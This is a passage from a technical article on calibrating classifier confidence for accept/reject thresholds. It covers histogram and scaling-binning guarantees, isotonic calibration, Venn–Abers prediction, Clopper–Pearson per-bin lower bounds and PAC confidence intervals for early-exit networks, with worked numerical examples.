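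*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives the same cube root for measuring a classifier's calibration error, with either kind of bin. It also shows that a smoother accuracy curve doesn't improve the rate, since a bin always treats the curve as flat. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* instead recommends a practical rule of using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Sun and colleagues criticise this as a heuristic that takes a lot of computation, but it has the advantage of giving a single confidence cut-off for each accuracy target.

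### A guarantee for every bin at once

The typical error is an average, and a user who relies on the table may want a limit on the error of every bin. Gupta and Ramdas proved one for equal-count bins. It starts from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to be from its true mean. If m outcomes between 0 and 1 have an average of $\hat{a}$ and a true mean of a, then

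$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat{a} - a| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability α and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

with the natural logarithm. For 150 outcomes and α = 0.1 the margin is 0.10. In other words, at least 90% of such samples have an average within ten percentage points of the truth. Halving the margin takes four times as many outcomes, whereas reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 widens it by only a third.

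With B bins there are B chances of an error. The probability that at least one bin is wrong is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each, so Gupta and Ramdas allow each bin a failure probability of α/B. Their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the held-out set, every bin accuracy is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

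of the true accuracy in that bin. The brackets mean rounding down. The theorem makes no assumption about the classifier or the shape of the accuracy curve. It does require independent held-out examples from the same source as the new cases.

This argument appears to have a gap. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent outcomes, but the same held-out examples are used to set the bin edges and to estimate the accuracy in each bin. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by splitting the held-out set, using one part to set the edges and the other to estimate the accuracies.

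Gupta and Ramdas showed that the split is unnecessary. With 101 examples and two bins, suppose the edge is the median confidence. Once the median is known, the 50 examples below it behave exactly like 50 fresh, independent draws from all cases with a confidence below that value, because knowing the edge gives no other information about them. The proof leaves out the median example's outcome because that example's confidence is known exactly. The same reasoning works for any number of edges. Each bin loses at most one example, which explains the −1 in the formula.

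The engineer has to fix the ranks of the bin edges, for instance at every hundredth example, before looking at the outcomes. Moving an edge until the bin above it reaches the target accuracy would invalidate the guarantee.

Zadrozny and Elkan's original algorithm keeps the edge examples in the averages. One extra outcome can change a bin's accuracy by at most 1/⌊n/B⌋, so Gupta and Ramdas add that amount to the margin. They state that 2,900 examples are enough for ten bins with ε = α = 0.1. Each bin then has 290 examples, and log(2 × 10/0.1) is about 5.30. The square root of 5.30/(2 × 289) is 0.0957, and adding 1/290, or 0.0034, gives 0.0992, just under 0.1. Leaving out the edge examples reduces the number needed to 2,660.

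Splitting the data requires more examples. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that the earlier proof needs about 17,500 examples for the same margin with ten bins, even for a weaker guarantee that covers one random new prediction instead of all bins at once. On the credit data, that weaker property held in practice with about 1,000 examples with splitting and 500 without.

Applied to the held-out sets in the PCEE experiments, the theorem gives these margins for a single exit with α = 0.1:

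| Held-out set | Bins | Examples per bin | Margin ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 5,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR, 5,000 | 17 | 294 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR, 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet, about 51,000 | 37 | 1,385 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, about 51,000 | 50 | 1,024 | 0.06 |

These figures assume equal-count bins without smoothing. With PCEE's 50 bins, a measured accuracy of 85% on CIFAR guarantees only that the true accuracy is at least 66%. To be sure of meeting a target in every accepted bin, the program would have to require a measured accuracy 19 percentage points above it. No bin could then pass for a target above 81%, but Mofakhami and colleagues used targets of up to 93% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the program could guarantee targets up to about 94%.

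In most bins, the measured accuracy will be much closer to the true accuracy than these margins. With 100 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of three points. The margin is 19 points because it has to hold for all 50 bins at once, and because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest case, a true accuracy of 50%. Exact binomial intervals use the measured accuracy and are narrower when it is near 100%. For a slightly randomised version of the algorithm, Gupta and Ramdas also bound the expected ECE of the corrected confidence by about $\sqrt{B/(2n)}$, which is 7 points for the CIFAR sets and 2 for ImageNet.

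With equal-width bins, the margin depends on how many examples each bin contains. A bin with ten examples would have a margin of 0.59, making its accuracy almost useless as a guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover PCEE-WS, because smoothing brings in outcomes from neighbouring bins, where the true accuracy may be different.

For users who can freely choose the number of bins, B, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. They call this advice subjective because it depends on how much precision in each bin a user will give up to have more bins. All three numbers are below the cube root of the number of examples, and the 10 bins suggested for 5,000 examples are a fifth of what PCEE uses.

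### Scaling-binning

One way to keep many bins is to use a fitted curve to set each bin's value, as Kumar and colleagues do in *scaling-binning*, the method described earlier. It divides the held-out set into three parts. The program fits the curve, which has only a few adjustable numbers, to the first part and uses the second to set the edges of equal-count bins. It then averages the curve's values in each bin at the confidences from the third part.

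Up to constant and logarithmic factors, histogram binning with B bins needs about B/ε² examples to reach a calibration error of ε, while scaling-binning needs about 1/ε² + B. For 50 bins and an error of 0.05, these formulas give 20,000 and 450 examples. The actual requirements differ because of the omitted factors, but extra bins add few examples to what scaling-binning needs because it uses every outcome in the first part of the data to fit the same curve. Histogram binning uses each outcome only for its own bin.

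The saving depends on how well the curve fits the classifier. The guarantee compares scaling-binning with the best curve in the chosen family, so if no curve in that family fits well, some error can remain even with unlimited examples. Histogram binning does not have this limit. On the credit data, Gupta and Ramdas found that scaling-binning was nearly the best method with 1,000 held-out examples and competitive with histogram binning at 3,000, but histogram binning was more accurate at 7,000.

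## Comparison with isotonic calibration

In a histogram-binning table, measured accuracy can fall as confidence rises, and with 50 bins of 100 examples each, this will happen often. If two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 90% and 91%, the more confident bin has the lower measured accuracy more than a third of the time. *Isotonic calibration* prevents this by requiring estimated accuracy to stay level or rise with confidence. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed it for classifiers in 2002, a year after histogram binning.

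### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

For held-out examples with raw confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), isotonic calibration finds the non-decreasing function g that minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - g(c_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The program then uses $g(c)$ in place of the bin accuracy and accepts a prediction if $g(c) \ge t$. The choice of squared error matters little, since the same function also minimises cross-entropy, according to *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024).

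An algorithm from 1955, *pool adjacent violators*, finds g exactly:

1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and make each one a block. Examples with identical confidence start in the same block.
2. Give each block a value, the share of its examples that the classifier labelled correctly.
3. Wherever a block has a higher value than the next one up, merge the two and recompute the share.
4. Compare the merged block with the one below it, and merge again if the order is still wrong.
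5. Stop when the values never fall.

Merging works because two neighbouring blocks in the wrong order must share one value in the best permitted fit, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the average. Eight invented examples show the steps:

| Raw confidence | Outcome | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.78 | 1 | 0.67 |
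| 0.83 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The examples at 0.61 and 0.66 are in the wrong order, so they merge into a block with a value of 0.50. The examples at 0.78 and 0.83 merge for the same reason and also get 0.50. The example at 0.72 has a value of 1, which is now higher than the value of the block above it, so it joins that block, which then has two correct answers out of three.

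### One target, one cut-off

The algorithm can also start from bins instead of single examples. Suppose the engineer splits the 0.8–0.9 bin of the five-bin example in half, at a confidence of 0.85:

| Raw confidence | Held-out predictions | Correct | Bin accuracy | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 200 | 142 | 0.710 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 110 | 92 | 0.836 | 0.82 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 140 | 113 | 0.807 | 0.82 |
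| 0.90 to 1.00 | 300 | 282 | 0.940 | 0.94 |

With a target of t = 0.81, the plain table accepts a prediction with a confidence of 0.83 but rejects one with a confidence of 0.87. Isotonic calibration merges the two halves, gives both a value of 0.82 and accepts both. At t = 0.83, the plain table still accepts the less confident half, while isotonic calibration rejects both.

The dip is probably noise. The two accuracies differ by 2.9 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is 4.9 points. If both halves had the same true accuracy, a dip at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time.

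Because g never decreases, any prediction with higher confidence than an accepted one is also accepted. Isotonic calibration therefore converts each accuracy target into a single cut-off on raw confidence, and it can't select any set of predictions that a plain confidence threshold couldn't.

The cut-off from isotonic calibration also minimizes Chow's loss on the held-out set, where a rejection counts as 1 − t of an error. Accepting a block of m examples with accuracy a changes the total loss by m(t − a), so accepting a block reduces the loss only if a is above t. Splitting a block never helps, because the upper part is never more accurate than the lower part; if it were, the algorithm would have kept them separate.

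At t = 0.81, a cut-off of 0.80 gives 63 errors and 450 rejections, for a loss of 148.5. Cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90 give losses of 151.4 and 151.0. The plain table's selection, which has a gap, gives a loss of 148.1, but that small advantage will carry over to new predictions only if the dip is real.

*PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) shows the same thing geometrically. In this setting, a ROC curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted, for every cut-off. Pool adjacent violators keeps only the cut-offs on the curve's convex hull. The cut-off of 0.85 lies below the hull, so it is not chosen for any accuracy target.

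### Blocks compared with bins

Isotonic calibration sets the bin edges and the number of bins from the data, without tuning. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that isotonic regression on n right-or-wrong outcomes can produce at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ different values, or roughly 260 for 5,000 examples. Their simulations suggest that the typical number grows only as the cube root of n. Sun and colleagues derived the same rate for the best number of histogram bins.

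Berta, Bach and Jordan compared isotonic calibration with fixed bins on a task with two classes of forest cover. As they made the fixed bins finer, the bins began to fit noise in the held-out set, and the loss on test data rose. The isotonic fit stopped adding blocks at about the point where the test loss was lowest. However, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* warns that on small held-out sets, isotonic calibration is more prone to overfitting than methods with only a few adjustable parameters.

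One reason is that a block has no minimum size, which matters most at the top of the confidence range. If the most confident held-out prediction is correct, the top block has a value of exactly 100%, because no less confident example can lower it. Suppose the true accuracy near the top is 94% and no confidences are tied. The top block then has a value of 100% in 94% of held-out sets, and the run of correct predictions at the top averages about 16. New predictions in this block pass a target of 99%, although the classifier gets 6% of them wrong.

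The same effect at the bottom of the range is harmless, because a block with a value of 0 only leads to rejections. Ties reduce the problem at the top. If hundreds of confidences round to exactly 1, they start in one block, and a single error among them keeps the block's value below 100%.

Some engineers limit the output to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98. This avoids claims of certainty, but a block of three correct answers would still get 0.98 and pass a target of 95%. Merging the top block with the blocks below it until it holds at least, say, 100 examples addresses the cause, which is that the block is too small.

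Every prediction in a block gets the same value, so the program accepts or rejects the whole block. A small change in the target can therefore make coverage jump. In the split-bin example, raising t from 0.82 to 0.83 moves the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers coverage from 55% to 30%. Histogram bins cause similar jumps, but isotonic blocks can be much wider than the bins an engineer would choose.

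Empty bins are not a problem, because g can assign a confidence between two blocks any value between those blocks' values and still never decrease. For a confidence outside the range of the held-out set, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* uses the value at the nearest end of that range. A cautious user might reject such predictions instead.

#### When accuracy really falls

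The method relies on the assumption that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. Suppose the top bin of the five-bin example splits as follows:

| Raw confidence | Held-out predictions | Correct | Bin accuracy | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 150 | 147 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 150 | 135 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

This drop of eight points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It might happen if the classifier gives its highest scores to a kind of image it classifies less accurately. With t = 0.92, isotonic calibration accepts both halves because the block as a whole meets the target, even though the more confident half falls short. A plain table would accept only the less confident half.

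According to *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022), the key limitation of isotonic calibration is its assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The paper proposes a method that relaxes this assumption. A simpler precaution is to compare the isotonic values with the accuracies of a few large bins. If accuracy falls by half a standard error from one bin to the next, there is good reason to merge them, but a fall of three standard errors is a reason to distrust the score.

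### Guarantees for isotonic calibration

Isotonic calibration has zero calibration error on the held-out set because each block's value is the share of correct answers in that block, but this does not show that the error will be low on new data. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, point out that every binning method also has zero error on the held-out set if it gives each bin its own average.

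Rossellini and colleagues proved what they describe as the first useful bound on the expected calibration error on new data that makes no assumption about the accuracy curve. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ with $n$ examples, so halving it takes about 64 times as many. An earlier result gives the faster rate $n^{-1/3}$, which needs only about eight times as many, but it assumes that the accuracy curve's rises and falls add up to a finite total.

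For held-out sets of ordinary size, the slower rate is only of theoretical interest. With 5,000 examples, 17 blocks and a failure probability of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives an error limit above 100 percentage points. With 51,000 examples and 37 blocks, it gives 74 points. The actual error would normally be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The limit also applies only to the average error across blocks. A top block with 100% confidence and 80% accuracy adds very little to that average if it receives only 1% of predictions. Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy for every block requires a limit on each block's error.

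For a histogram bin, such a limit follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of correct answers among examples chosen without looking at their outcomes. Pool adjacent violators uses the outcomes to place its block edges, and the usual binomial calculation doesn't account for this selection. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% at every confidence. A fixed bin of five examples then has a 33% chance of being all correct, and a fixed bin of 16 has a 3% chance. The top isotonic block is all correct 80% of the time, whatever size it turns out to have.

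One solution is to use a margin that holds for every block the algorithm could have chosen. Rossellini and colleagues use this idea in their proof. A sorted list of 1,000 examples contains 500,500 possible blocks. If a failure probability of 0.1 is split across all of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 18 percentage points for a block of 250 examples. With five fixed bins of similar size, the margin is just under 10 percentage points.

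The other solution is to split the held-out set, as in the earlier proofs for histogram binning. The engineer runs the algorithm on one part and measures each block's accuracy on the other. This makes the binomial calculation valid again but leaves fewer examples in each block.

### Venn–Abers prediction and centred isotonic regression

*Venn–Abers prediction* addresses isotonic calibration's lack of a guarantee by producing two numbers instead of one. It adds the new prediction to the held-out set and runs isotonic calibration twice, first treating the prediction as wrong and then as correct. The two runs give the values $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively, at the new prediction's confidence.

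Ordinary isotonic calibration, fitted to the eight held-out examples above, gives a new prediction with a confidence of 0.93 a value of 1. If the prediction counts as wrong, it merges with the example at 0.91 and the block of three below, which makes three correct out of five, so $p_0 = 0.6$. If it counts as correct, it stays in the top block and $p_1 = 1$. The wide gap shows how little evidence there was for a value of 1. In a block of 250 examples with 205 correct, the two numbers would be about 0.817 and 0.821 if the block's edges stayed in place.

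*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) made the method fast enough for large data sets and proved a guarantee for held-out sets of any size. Under the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from the same source, one of the two numbers is perfectly calibrated, namely $p_0$ when the prediction is wrong and $p_1$ when it is right.

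The user doesn't know whether $p_0$ or $p_1$ applies, so the theorem does not guarantee an accuracy of at least t when the user accepts predictions with $p_0 \ge t$. That rule is more cautious than using $p_1$, but $p_0$ is not a lower bound that holds with a stated probability. The guarantee also averages over possible held-out sets, so the engineer's particular set may be misleading.

Some programs combine the pair into one number, $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$, which is 0.71 in the small example. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), the paper that introduced the method, advises against discarding the pair because the distance between the two numbers gives information about uncertainty.

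*Centred isotonic regression* addresses the flat stretches by assigning each block's value only to the block's average confidence and joining these points with straight lines. If the top three bins in the five-bin example have average confidences of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, the corrected accuracy is 0.71, 0.82 and 0.94 at those points and rises steadily between them. A target of 0.81 then gives a cut-off of 0.841, and a target of 0.83 gives 0.858. With ordinary isotonic calibration, the same change in target moves the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90.

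Joining the block centres with straight lines assumes that accuracy rises steadily between them. This is often more plausible than a sudden step at the edge of a block, but the estimated accuracy at a given confidence is no longer the measured share of correct answers in a block.

### Measured comparisons

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a data set. Most use tabular data, and the rest use images. The benchmark fits each calibration method on validation predictions and scores it on test predictions.

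The main score is the improvement in the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. A method's win rate is the share of competing methods it beats in an experiment.

Smooth methods generally did better than binning methods, and centred isotonic regression did better than ordinary isotonic regression. On 832 two-class experiments with classical models for tabular data, no method won much more than 60% of its comparisons. Uncorrected probabilities won about 50%, and the binning methods made the predictions worse. On 13 two-class image experiments, uncorrected probabilities won less than 20% of their comparisons, and Venn–Abers prediction came fourth.

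These rankings measure the quality of probabilities, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of a thresholded set. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the Brier score is, apart from a constant, twice Chow's loss averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. Flat stretches increase this average loss because they make it harder to separate the predictions to accept from those to reject at many targets. For a user with one fixed target, only errors that move predictions across that target matter, so a method could rank low overall and still give a good cut-off for t = 0.95.

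The experiments with more than two classes are less similar to PCEE because histogram binning and isotonic calibration corrected the probability of each class separately, while a confidence-to-accuracy table uses only the predicted label. Applied class by class on ImageNet, both methods made the Brier score worse, as did centred isotonic regression. *CalArena* notes that the methods could rank differently for the predicted label alone.

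A smaller study shows how much damage the class-by-class approach can do. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, recalibrated seven image classifiers using predictions that Gupta and Ramdas had published. These are the averages for the versions that rescale the corrected probabilities to add up to 1:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Brier score × 100 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 Brier score × 100 |
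|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95.1% | 0.781 | 77.5% | 0.327 |
| Histogram binning | 89.0% | 1.237 | 48.3% | 0.532 |
| Isotonic calibration | 95.0% | 0.770 | 77.0% | 0.324 |
| Smoothed isotonic calibration | 95.0% | 0.764 | 77.3% | 0.320 |

The smoothed version resembles centred isotonic regression but uses the median of each block. Histogram binning probably did so badly because equal-count bins are too coarse for rare classes. If each of 100 classes makes up 1% of the images and there are ten bins, the top bin for a class holds 10% of all images. At most a tenth of them can belong to that class, so no corrected probability can exceed 0.1.

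A confidence-to-accuracy table never changes the predicted label, so it can't cause this loss of accuracy. Resin's results are therefore a reason not to correct classes separately, but they don't show that isotonic calibration picks better thresholds than PCEE's table.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested a setting closer to PCEE, correcting only the confidence of the chosen answer. Their model, Laya, picks one of several options the user supplies, such as categories for a support ticket. The test used 1,065 items written and labelled by a language model, divided into four groups by question type and number of options. Khan and Misri fitted each method to four fifths of the items in a group and tested it on the rest.

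The calibration error, averaged over the groups, was 0.143 before correction. Over ten random divisions of the data, isotonic calibration reduced it to 0.074 and histogram binning to 0.076, a difference well within the variation between divisions. *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, reduced it to 0.046.

Isotonic calibration also needed the most data. It took about 80 labelled items per group to cut the error by more than 35%, compared with 40 for histogram binning and 20 for Platt scaling. In the smallest group, with 25 items, every isotonic value was exactly 0 or 1.

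Khan and Misri also measured the accuracy of accepted sets, but they did not use isotonic values. They chose cut-offs that targeted an average error of 10% and applied them to the remaining items. A single cut-off on raw confidence accepted 6.9% of items, with an error of 13.0%. A separate cut-off for each group accepted 45.4%, with an error of 10.3%. Temperature scaling in each group, followed by one common cut-off, accepted 46.3%, with an error of 10.5%.

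Most of the gain thus came from treating the groups separately. Isotonic calibration within each group would also amount to setting one cut-off per group on the raw confidence, so suitable raw cut-offs could accept any set that it could. Even with separate cut-offs, the error stayed at or below 10% in only four of the ten divisions.

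## A lower bound for each bin that holds with a stated probability

With Khan and Misri's cut-offs, the error rate on new data often exceeded the intended limit. A confidence-to-accuracy table has the same weakness, because each bin's accuracy is an estimate and the program accepts the bins whose estimates are high enough.

### Lucky bins

Suppose a bin holds 100 held-out examples and has a true accuracy of 78%, just below a target of 80%. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so there is a 37% chance that it is 80 or more and the bin passes when it should fail. That chance falls to 15% at a true accuracy of 75%, and to under 2% at 70%.

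When the 78% bin passes, its measured accuracy averages 82%. Overestimates and underestimates balance over the whole table but not among the accepted bins, because many underestimated bins miss the target.

The effect grows with the number of bins. If a table consists of 50 such bins, about 18 pass even though no part of the confidence range meets the target. There is a better than even chance that at least one bin has a measured accuracy of 87% or more. Real tables are rarely this bad, since many accepted bins have true accuracies well above the target. More examples also help. A bin with 1,000 examples and a true accuracy of 78% passes only 7% of the time.

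### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The remedy is to compare t with a lower bound on the bin's true accuracy instead of with the estimate. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard bound for a binomial proportion in 1934. For a bin with s correct answers out of n, take a candidate accuracy θ and compute the probability of doing at least this well:

$$P_\theta(S \ge s) = \sum_{j=s}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\,\theta^{j}(1-\theta)^{n-j}.$$

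This probability rises with θ. The lower bound L is the value of θ at which this probability equals the failure probability α. If the true accuracy were below L, the probability of a result of at least s would be less than α.

The lower bound L exceeds the true accuracy a only if $P_a(S \ge s) < \alpha$, which holds only when s is at or above some critical count. That count itself satisfies the inequality, so the chance of reaching it is below α. The chance that a held-out set gives a bound above a is therefore less than α, for any a and n.

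L is the α quantile of the Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution, so a spreadsheet can compute it. For 205 correct out of 250 and α = 0.01, the formula is BETA.INV(0.01, 205, 46). To see why, suppose we draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number that fall below θ has the same binomial distribution as S. At least s of them fall below θ exactly when the s-th smallest does, and the s-th smallest has a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution. The probability that S is at least s therefore equals the probability that a variable with this Beta distribution is below θ, and L is the θ at which that probability is α.

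If every example in the bin is correct, L is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With α = 0.01, one correct answer out of one gives a bound of 0.01, and three out of three give 0.22. A bin with no errors needs 21 examples to pass a target of 80%, 90 to pass 95% and 459 to pass 99%. Small bins get low bounds, so the program doesn't need a separate minimum count. An empty bin gets a bound of 0, so the program rejects it.

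The derivation requires a fixed bin whose outcomes are independent and have the same probability of being correct. Bins with edges chosen in advance meet this requirement. Gupta and Ramdas showed that equal-count bins also meet it if the engineer leaves out the examples that define the edges. Isotonic blocks don't meet it because their edges depend on the outcomes.

### Dividing the failure probability among bins

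A table with B bins has B bounds that could be wrong, so the engineer computes each with α/B instead of α, as in the guarantee for histogram binning. With probability at least 1 − α, all B bounds are then true. If they are, every bin with $L_m \ge t$ has a true accuracy of at least t, even if the user chose t after looking at the table.

For the five-bin example with an overall α of 0.05, each bin gets 0.01. The last column shows the bound from Hoeffding's inequality with the same failure probability:

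| Raw confidence | Correct | Bin accuracy | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 52 of 100 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 93 of 150 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 142 of 200 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 205 of 250 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 282 of 300 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

With t = 0.80, only the top bin passes. The program accepts 300 of the 1,000 predictions, compared with 550 when it used the bin accuracies.

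The bin from 0.8 to 0.9 may well meet the target, and 82% is the best estimate of its accuracy, but 250 examples are too few to rule out a true accuracy just below 80%. To pass, the bin would have needed 215 correct answers, or 86%. If its true accuracy is exactly 82%, it would get at least that many in only about 6% of held-out sets. To pass with a measured accuracy of 82%, it would need about 2,200 examples. A user who accepts a target of 75% can keep both bins.

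Hoeffding's inequality leads to the same decision at t = 0.80, but its margin for the top bin is nine percentage points instead of four, because it always allows for the noisiest case. The difference matters more in a table the size of PCEE's for CIFAR, which has 50 bins of 100 examples. Each bin gets a failure probability of 0.001. To pass a target of 80%, a bin needs 92 correct answers with Clopper–Pearson and 99 with Hoeffding. Even a bin with 100 correct answers has a Clopper–Pearson bound of only 93.3%, so no bin can pass a target above that.

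Dividing α lowers the bound less than dividing the examples does. The bound for the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 is 0.78 with the whole 0.05, 0.76 with a fifth of it and 0.73 with a fiftieth. But if the engineer also split the 1,000 examples into 50 equal bins, each would hold only 20, and even 20 correct out of 20 would give a bound of 0.71, so no bin could pass a target of 80%. Gupta and Ramdas use a separate table for each predicted class, which divides both α and the examples, and ten classes with five bins each also make 50 bins.

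More bins are affordable when the aim is only to detect miscalibration on average. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives the largest number of bins for a test of whether the ECE exceeds ε:

$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n^2 \varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1 - R/2)]^2} \right\rfloor,$$

where R is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives quantiles of the normal distribution. With 5,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and R = 0.1, the limit is seven bins. With 10,000 examples it is 28. Such a test pools weak evidence from all the bins, so doubling the data allows four times as many. A bound for every bin has to rely on each bin's own examples, and doubling the data allows at most about twice as many bins with the same margin.

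The shares of α can be unequal, as long as the engineer fixes them before seeing the outcomes. Giving 0.025 to each of the top two bins and nothing to the others raises the lower bound for the 0.8–0.9 bin to 0.77, which is still too low.

For a single target chosen in advance, the engineer doesn't have to divide α among the bins. The program tests the bins from the most confident downwards, each with the full α, and stops at the first failure. It can accept a bin whose accuracy is below the target only if the first such bin passes, which has probability at most α. In the example, the second bin still fails with a bound of 0.78, but the gain is larger with 50 bins. If a bin near the top fails, the program cannot accept any bin below it.

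The failure probability refers to the random draw of the held-out set. If many engineers each labelled 1,000 fresh examples for the same classifier, at least 95% of them would get a table in which all five bounds are true. The others might have one bound that is slightly too high or several that are far too high, and they couldn't tell from the table.

A weaker guarantee averages over new predictions as well as held-out sets. With ten bins, a margin of ten percentage points and α = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas need 1,500 examples for it, compared with 2,900 for a guarantee that covers all bins at once. But if a bin receives a tenth of the predictions, its bound could be wrong for every held-out set, so the weaker guarantee is of little use to someone whose cases fall in that bin.

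### Park and colleagues' method

Park, Li and colleagues (2020) combined Clopper–Pearson intervals with histogram binning in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for a result that is close to the truth with high probability.

They start with K bins fixed in advance and define the *true confidence* of an input x as the probability that the classifier is right, given that its confidence falls in the same bin as x's. This is the true bin accuracy. Instead of one number, their method gives each input an interval $\hat{C}(x)$. They call the method PAC if, for any distribution of the data,

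$$\Pr\bigl(\text{true confidence of } x \in \hat{C}(x) \text{ for every } x\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the held-out set. "For every x" looks like an impossible demand, but all inputs in a bin share one interval, so only K intervals have to be right.

Clopper–Pearson intervals with a failure probability of α/K in each bin provably meet this definition for any α and any number of examples. The chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the K failure probabilities, which is α. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Each interval splits its failure probability equally between its two ends, so each end gets α/(2K). An accuracy threshold uses only the lower end, which can therefore have the whole α/K.

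Park and colleagues tested the intervals on ResNet101, a 101-layer image network. They split 30,000 images from the ImageNet validation set into 20,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and used 20 bins with α = 0.01. The ECE was 4.79% for raw confidence, 1.66% after temperature scaling and 0.99% after histogram binning. The intervals contained the accuracy measured on the test images in all 20 bins. The ECE lies between 0% and 3.76%, depending on which value one takes from each interval.

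Getting the guarantee means accepting that range. If each bin held 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90% would give a lower bound of about 86%. The published intervals were wider because they used only 2,000 calibration images. The proof is the reason to trust the intervals, because an experiment with one split and 20 bins is only a weak test of a 99% guarantee.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, had published a bound for all bins at once a few months earlier. For a bin with n examples and a measured accuracy of $\hat{a}$, their margin is

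$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})\log(3B/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{3\log(3B/\alpha)}{n}.$$

The first term shrinks as the measured accuracy approaches 100%, while Hoeffding's margin stays the same. In small bins, the second term cancels this advantage. For the top bin of the five-bin example, the margin is 10 points, slightly wider than Hoeffding's. With 3,000 examples and the same accuracy, it would be 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the two-sided Hoeffding margin.

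Gupta and colleagues also proved that methods such as temperature scaling can't have this kind of guarantee. Temperature scaling maps different confidences to different values, so it never pools examples. If confidence is continuous, practically no held-out example has exactly the same confidence as a new prediction, and without assumptions about the accuracy curve, examples with similar confidence can't be used to prove anything about the accuracy at that exact confidence. For some distributions, any valid interval for this accuracy must have an average width of at least 0.5 − α, however many examples there are. Pooling avoids this problem by bounding the average accuracy of a bin instead. The ECE of 1.66% after temperature scaling is a good result for that network, but no theorem guarantees a similar result for another network.

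### Bounding the errors of two models together

In the second ImageNet experiment, Park and colleagues added an exit with a confidence threshold γ a quarter of the way through ResNet101 to speed it up. The user chooses how far the error may rise above the full network's, in this case two percentage points. The full network was wrong on 22.32% of test images, so the highest error allowed was 24.32%.

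This calculation doesn't bound the accuracy of single bins. An early exit changes the total error only when the program stops there and the full network would have given a different label. Let r be the share of all images for which this happens. Among those images, let $e_1$ be the error rate of the exit and $e_2$ that of the full network. The rise in error is then

$$r\,(e_1 - e_2).$$

The method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the three quantities, giving each interval a third of the overall failure probability, which was 0.001. It combines the upper ends for r and $e_1$ with the lower ends for r and $e_2$ to get the largest plausible rise. It then picks the lowest γ that keeps this rise within the limit.

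| Method | Error | Operations per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 22.32% | 7.83 |
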